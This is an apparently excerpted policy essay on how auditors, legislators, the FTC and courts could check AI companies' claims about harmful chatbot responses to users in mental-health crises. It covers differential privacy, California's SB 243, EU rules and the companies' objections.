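If OpenAI used the pilot's terms for a mental-health audit, the auditors could probably review and re-run its internal tests. They could not recompute the 65%, because the terms mention transcripts from training and testing but not conversations with users. Even if OpenAI added those conversations, it could ask the auditors to redact the baseline rate, the number readers most need, because that rate is non-public information.

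### Sharing data without exposing users

Removing names from a conversation about suicide may not protect the user's privacy, because a mention of a school, a rare illness or a recent death in the family could still identify them. But an auditor can check the rate of harmful responses without taking any conversations out of the company.

Clinicians could read the sample on the company's premises, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only their grades. Or the auditor could write software for the company to run on its logs, and receive only the totals. The second approach exposes less text, but the auditor has to trust the company to run the software on the right data. It also can't replace blind regrading, which requires someone to read the conversations.

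Published totals can reveal something about individuals when groups are small. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting this risk, adds random noise to each total:

published count = true count + noise

If each person can add at most one to the count, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise.

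Suppose a company counts users who received an undesired response and sets ε to 0.1. The noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 14. This makes almost no difference to a count of 42,000 users, but it would largely hide a count of 10. A company could therefore publish an overall baseline rate with very strong privacy protection, but breakdowns by small town or rare condition would be useless.

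Transluce released MHUsage, a privacy-protecting dataset describing how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. An audit of failure rates would also require companies to share grades of the chatbots' responses.

### Who pays, who chooses and who is liable

Financial auditors and drug regulators have long had to check claims by companies that control the evidence. The table compares the US versions of both systems with Transluce's evaluation:

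| | Audit of a public company | Approval of a drug | Transluce's mental-health evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company | The drug maker pays for its trials and contributes fees toward the review | The AI companies did not pay for it |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | A committee of the company's board | The regulator uses its own staff | Transluce chose the project, and the companies decided what access to give |
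| Who is liable? | Company and auditor can both face lawsuits and penalties | Mainly the drug maker | No special rules for evaluators |

The company pays its auditor in both of the older systems, so payment alone need not disqualify an auditor. Payment is more dangerous when the auditor fears losing the client and faces no penalty for a bad audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

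Drug regulation offers a stronger check, since the regulator can demand the underlying data, inspect trial sites and refuse approval. Such a review would be hard to apply to every chatbot update, because it takes months and companies release several models a year. Auditing a company's measurement system once a year, plus a few randomly chosen claims, would be more practical.

Two proposals would make auditors less dependent on money from the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the initial money. With a common fund, one company could not punish an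 evaluator by withdrawing its payment. But if the industry body also chose the evaluators, they might avoid findings that embarrassed the whole industry.

### What the law requires

The July 2025 draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators of companion chatbots to submit to regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results. Operators would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). An industry coalition called the notice, reporting and audit requirements too onerous.

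As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require audits. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include only this information, and the state will publish data from it.

A count of referrals is weak evidence of safety. It could rise because the chatbot responds better, because more people use it, or because it shows a crisis banner to people who aren't in crisis, such as a student who says homework is killing them. The dropped count of detected cases would have let readers calculate a referral rate. For example, 900,000 referrals in a million detected conversations would be a rate of 90%. That rate would still depend on the detector, but it would be much more informative than the number of referrals alone.

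It is also unclear which chatbots the law covers. The committee's analysis distinguishes companion chatbots from general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, but the law's definition includes, with some exceptions, any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A law that forced companies to publish failure rates could face a constitutional challenge. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary warned that even the anonymous counts required by the draft of SB 243 might be compelled speech, because a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. The committee also noted that SB 243 required much less than that law and that preventing suicide is a compelling government interest.

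In September 2026, California enacted a law named after Adam Raine that requires safety plans for chatbots, sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. These requirements may well protect teenagers, but none of them would verify a company's claims about how often its chatbot gives harmful responses.

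California has adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. It is unclear whether auditors will have to check claims about mental health. Congress, state legislatures and the industry have also produced audit proposals. Requiring audits would not determine what auditors should measure, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want remain very hard to design.

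European Union rules provide for more access. Companies that sign its code of practice must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or no evaluator can be found, according to a summary in Future of Life Institute (2025). Draft rules would also let the European Commission demand any level of access that a company gives its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute (2026). However, systemic risks are large-scale risks from powerful models, and harmful replies to people in crisis may not qualify.

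### What regulators and courts could compel

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims without any new AI law. A claim is deceptive if what it says or omits is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC could ask OpenAI what evidence it had in October 2025 for the 65% figure. A true figure could still be deceptive if it left consumers with a false impression, but proving that a missing baseline made a claim deceptive would be harder than proving that a company made up a number.

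CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the public may never see the documents. But a settlement can include continuing audits. The FTC's 2011 privacy settlement with Google, for example, required independent audits every two years for 20 years.

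The former federal regulators who criticized OpenAI's figures in a piece for Georgetown Law want government agencies to conduct the audits, or at least be able to review them. They also want companies to directly notify users who received harmful sycophantic replies. Government auditors would not depend on the companies they audit for work, but they would need clinicians and engineers, and users might object to officials reading their private conversations.

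Lawsuits could produce evidence sooner. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, plaintiffs could request the taxonomies, the grader's instructions and the counts behind the 65%. The case brought by the eight attorneys general is particularly relevant because it concerns OpenAI's safety claims. But judges can seal commercially sensitive or private documents, and a settlement can end a case before any documents become public. Lawyers also look for evidence that helps their client, so the evidence that emerges may be far from representative.

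Discovery can also expose users' private information, because a company may seek a plaintiff's medical history or other conversations. In its February 2026 update on the lawsuits, OpenAI said it seeks only information relevant to the case and the specific allegations.

### The companies' objections

Privacy is the companies' best objection to giving auditors access, since auditors may need to read conversations that users never expected a stranger to see. It is a good reason to keep transcripts on the company's premises and to ask for users' consent where possible, but it is not a good reason to withhold an overall failure rate.

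Cost matters much more for small companies. At five minutes per grade and an assumed $200 an hour, having two clinicians grade 2,000 conversations would cost roughly $67,000. If failures are so rare that the clinicians must grade 20,000, the cost would rise to roughly $670,000. OpenAI could easily afford either, but a start-up with a few thousand users might not be able to. A law could exempt small operators or let them share an auditor.

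Companies can also object that publishing a detector would help users evade it, just as publishing a test lets developers train on it. An auditor can largely avoid both problems by keeping the details of the detector and test confidential and publishing only its methods and results.

Audit rules can encourage companies to game them. If regulators judged chatbots by the number of referrals, companies could improve their results by showing more crisis banners, even to people who don't need them. An auditor who also counted needless referrals and read a random sample of conversations would notice this.

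The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside checks can help confirm safety claims and add independence, but recommends them only "where appropriate". If a company decides when an audit is appropriate, it can submit only the claims it expects to pass.
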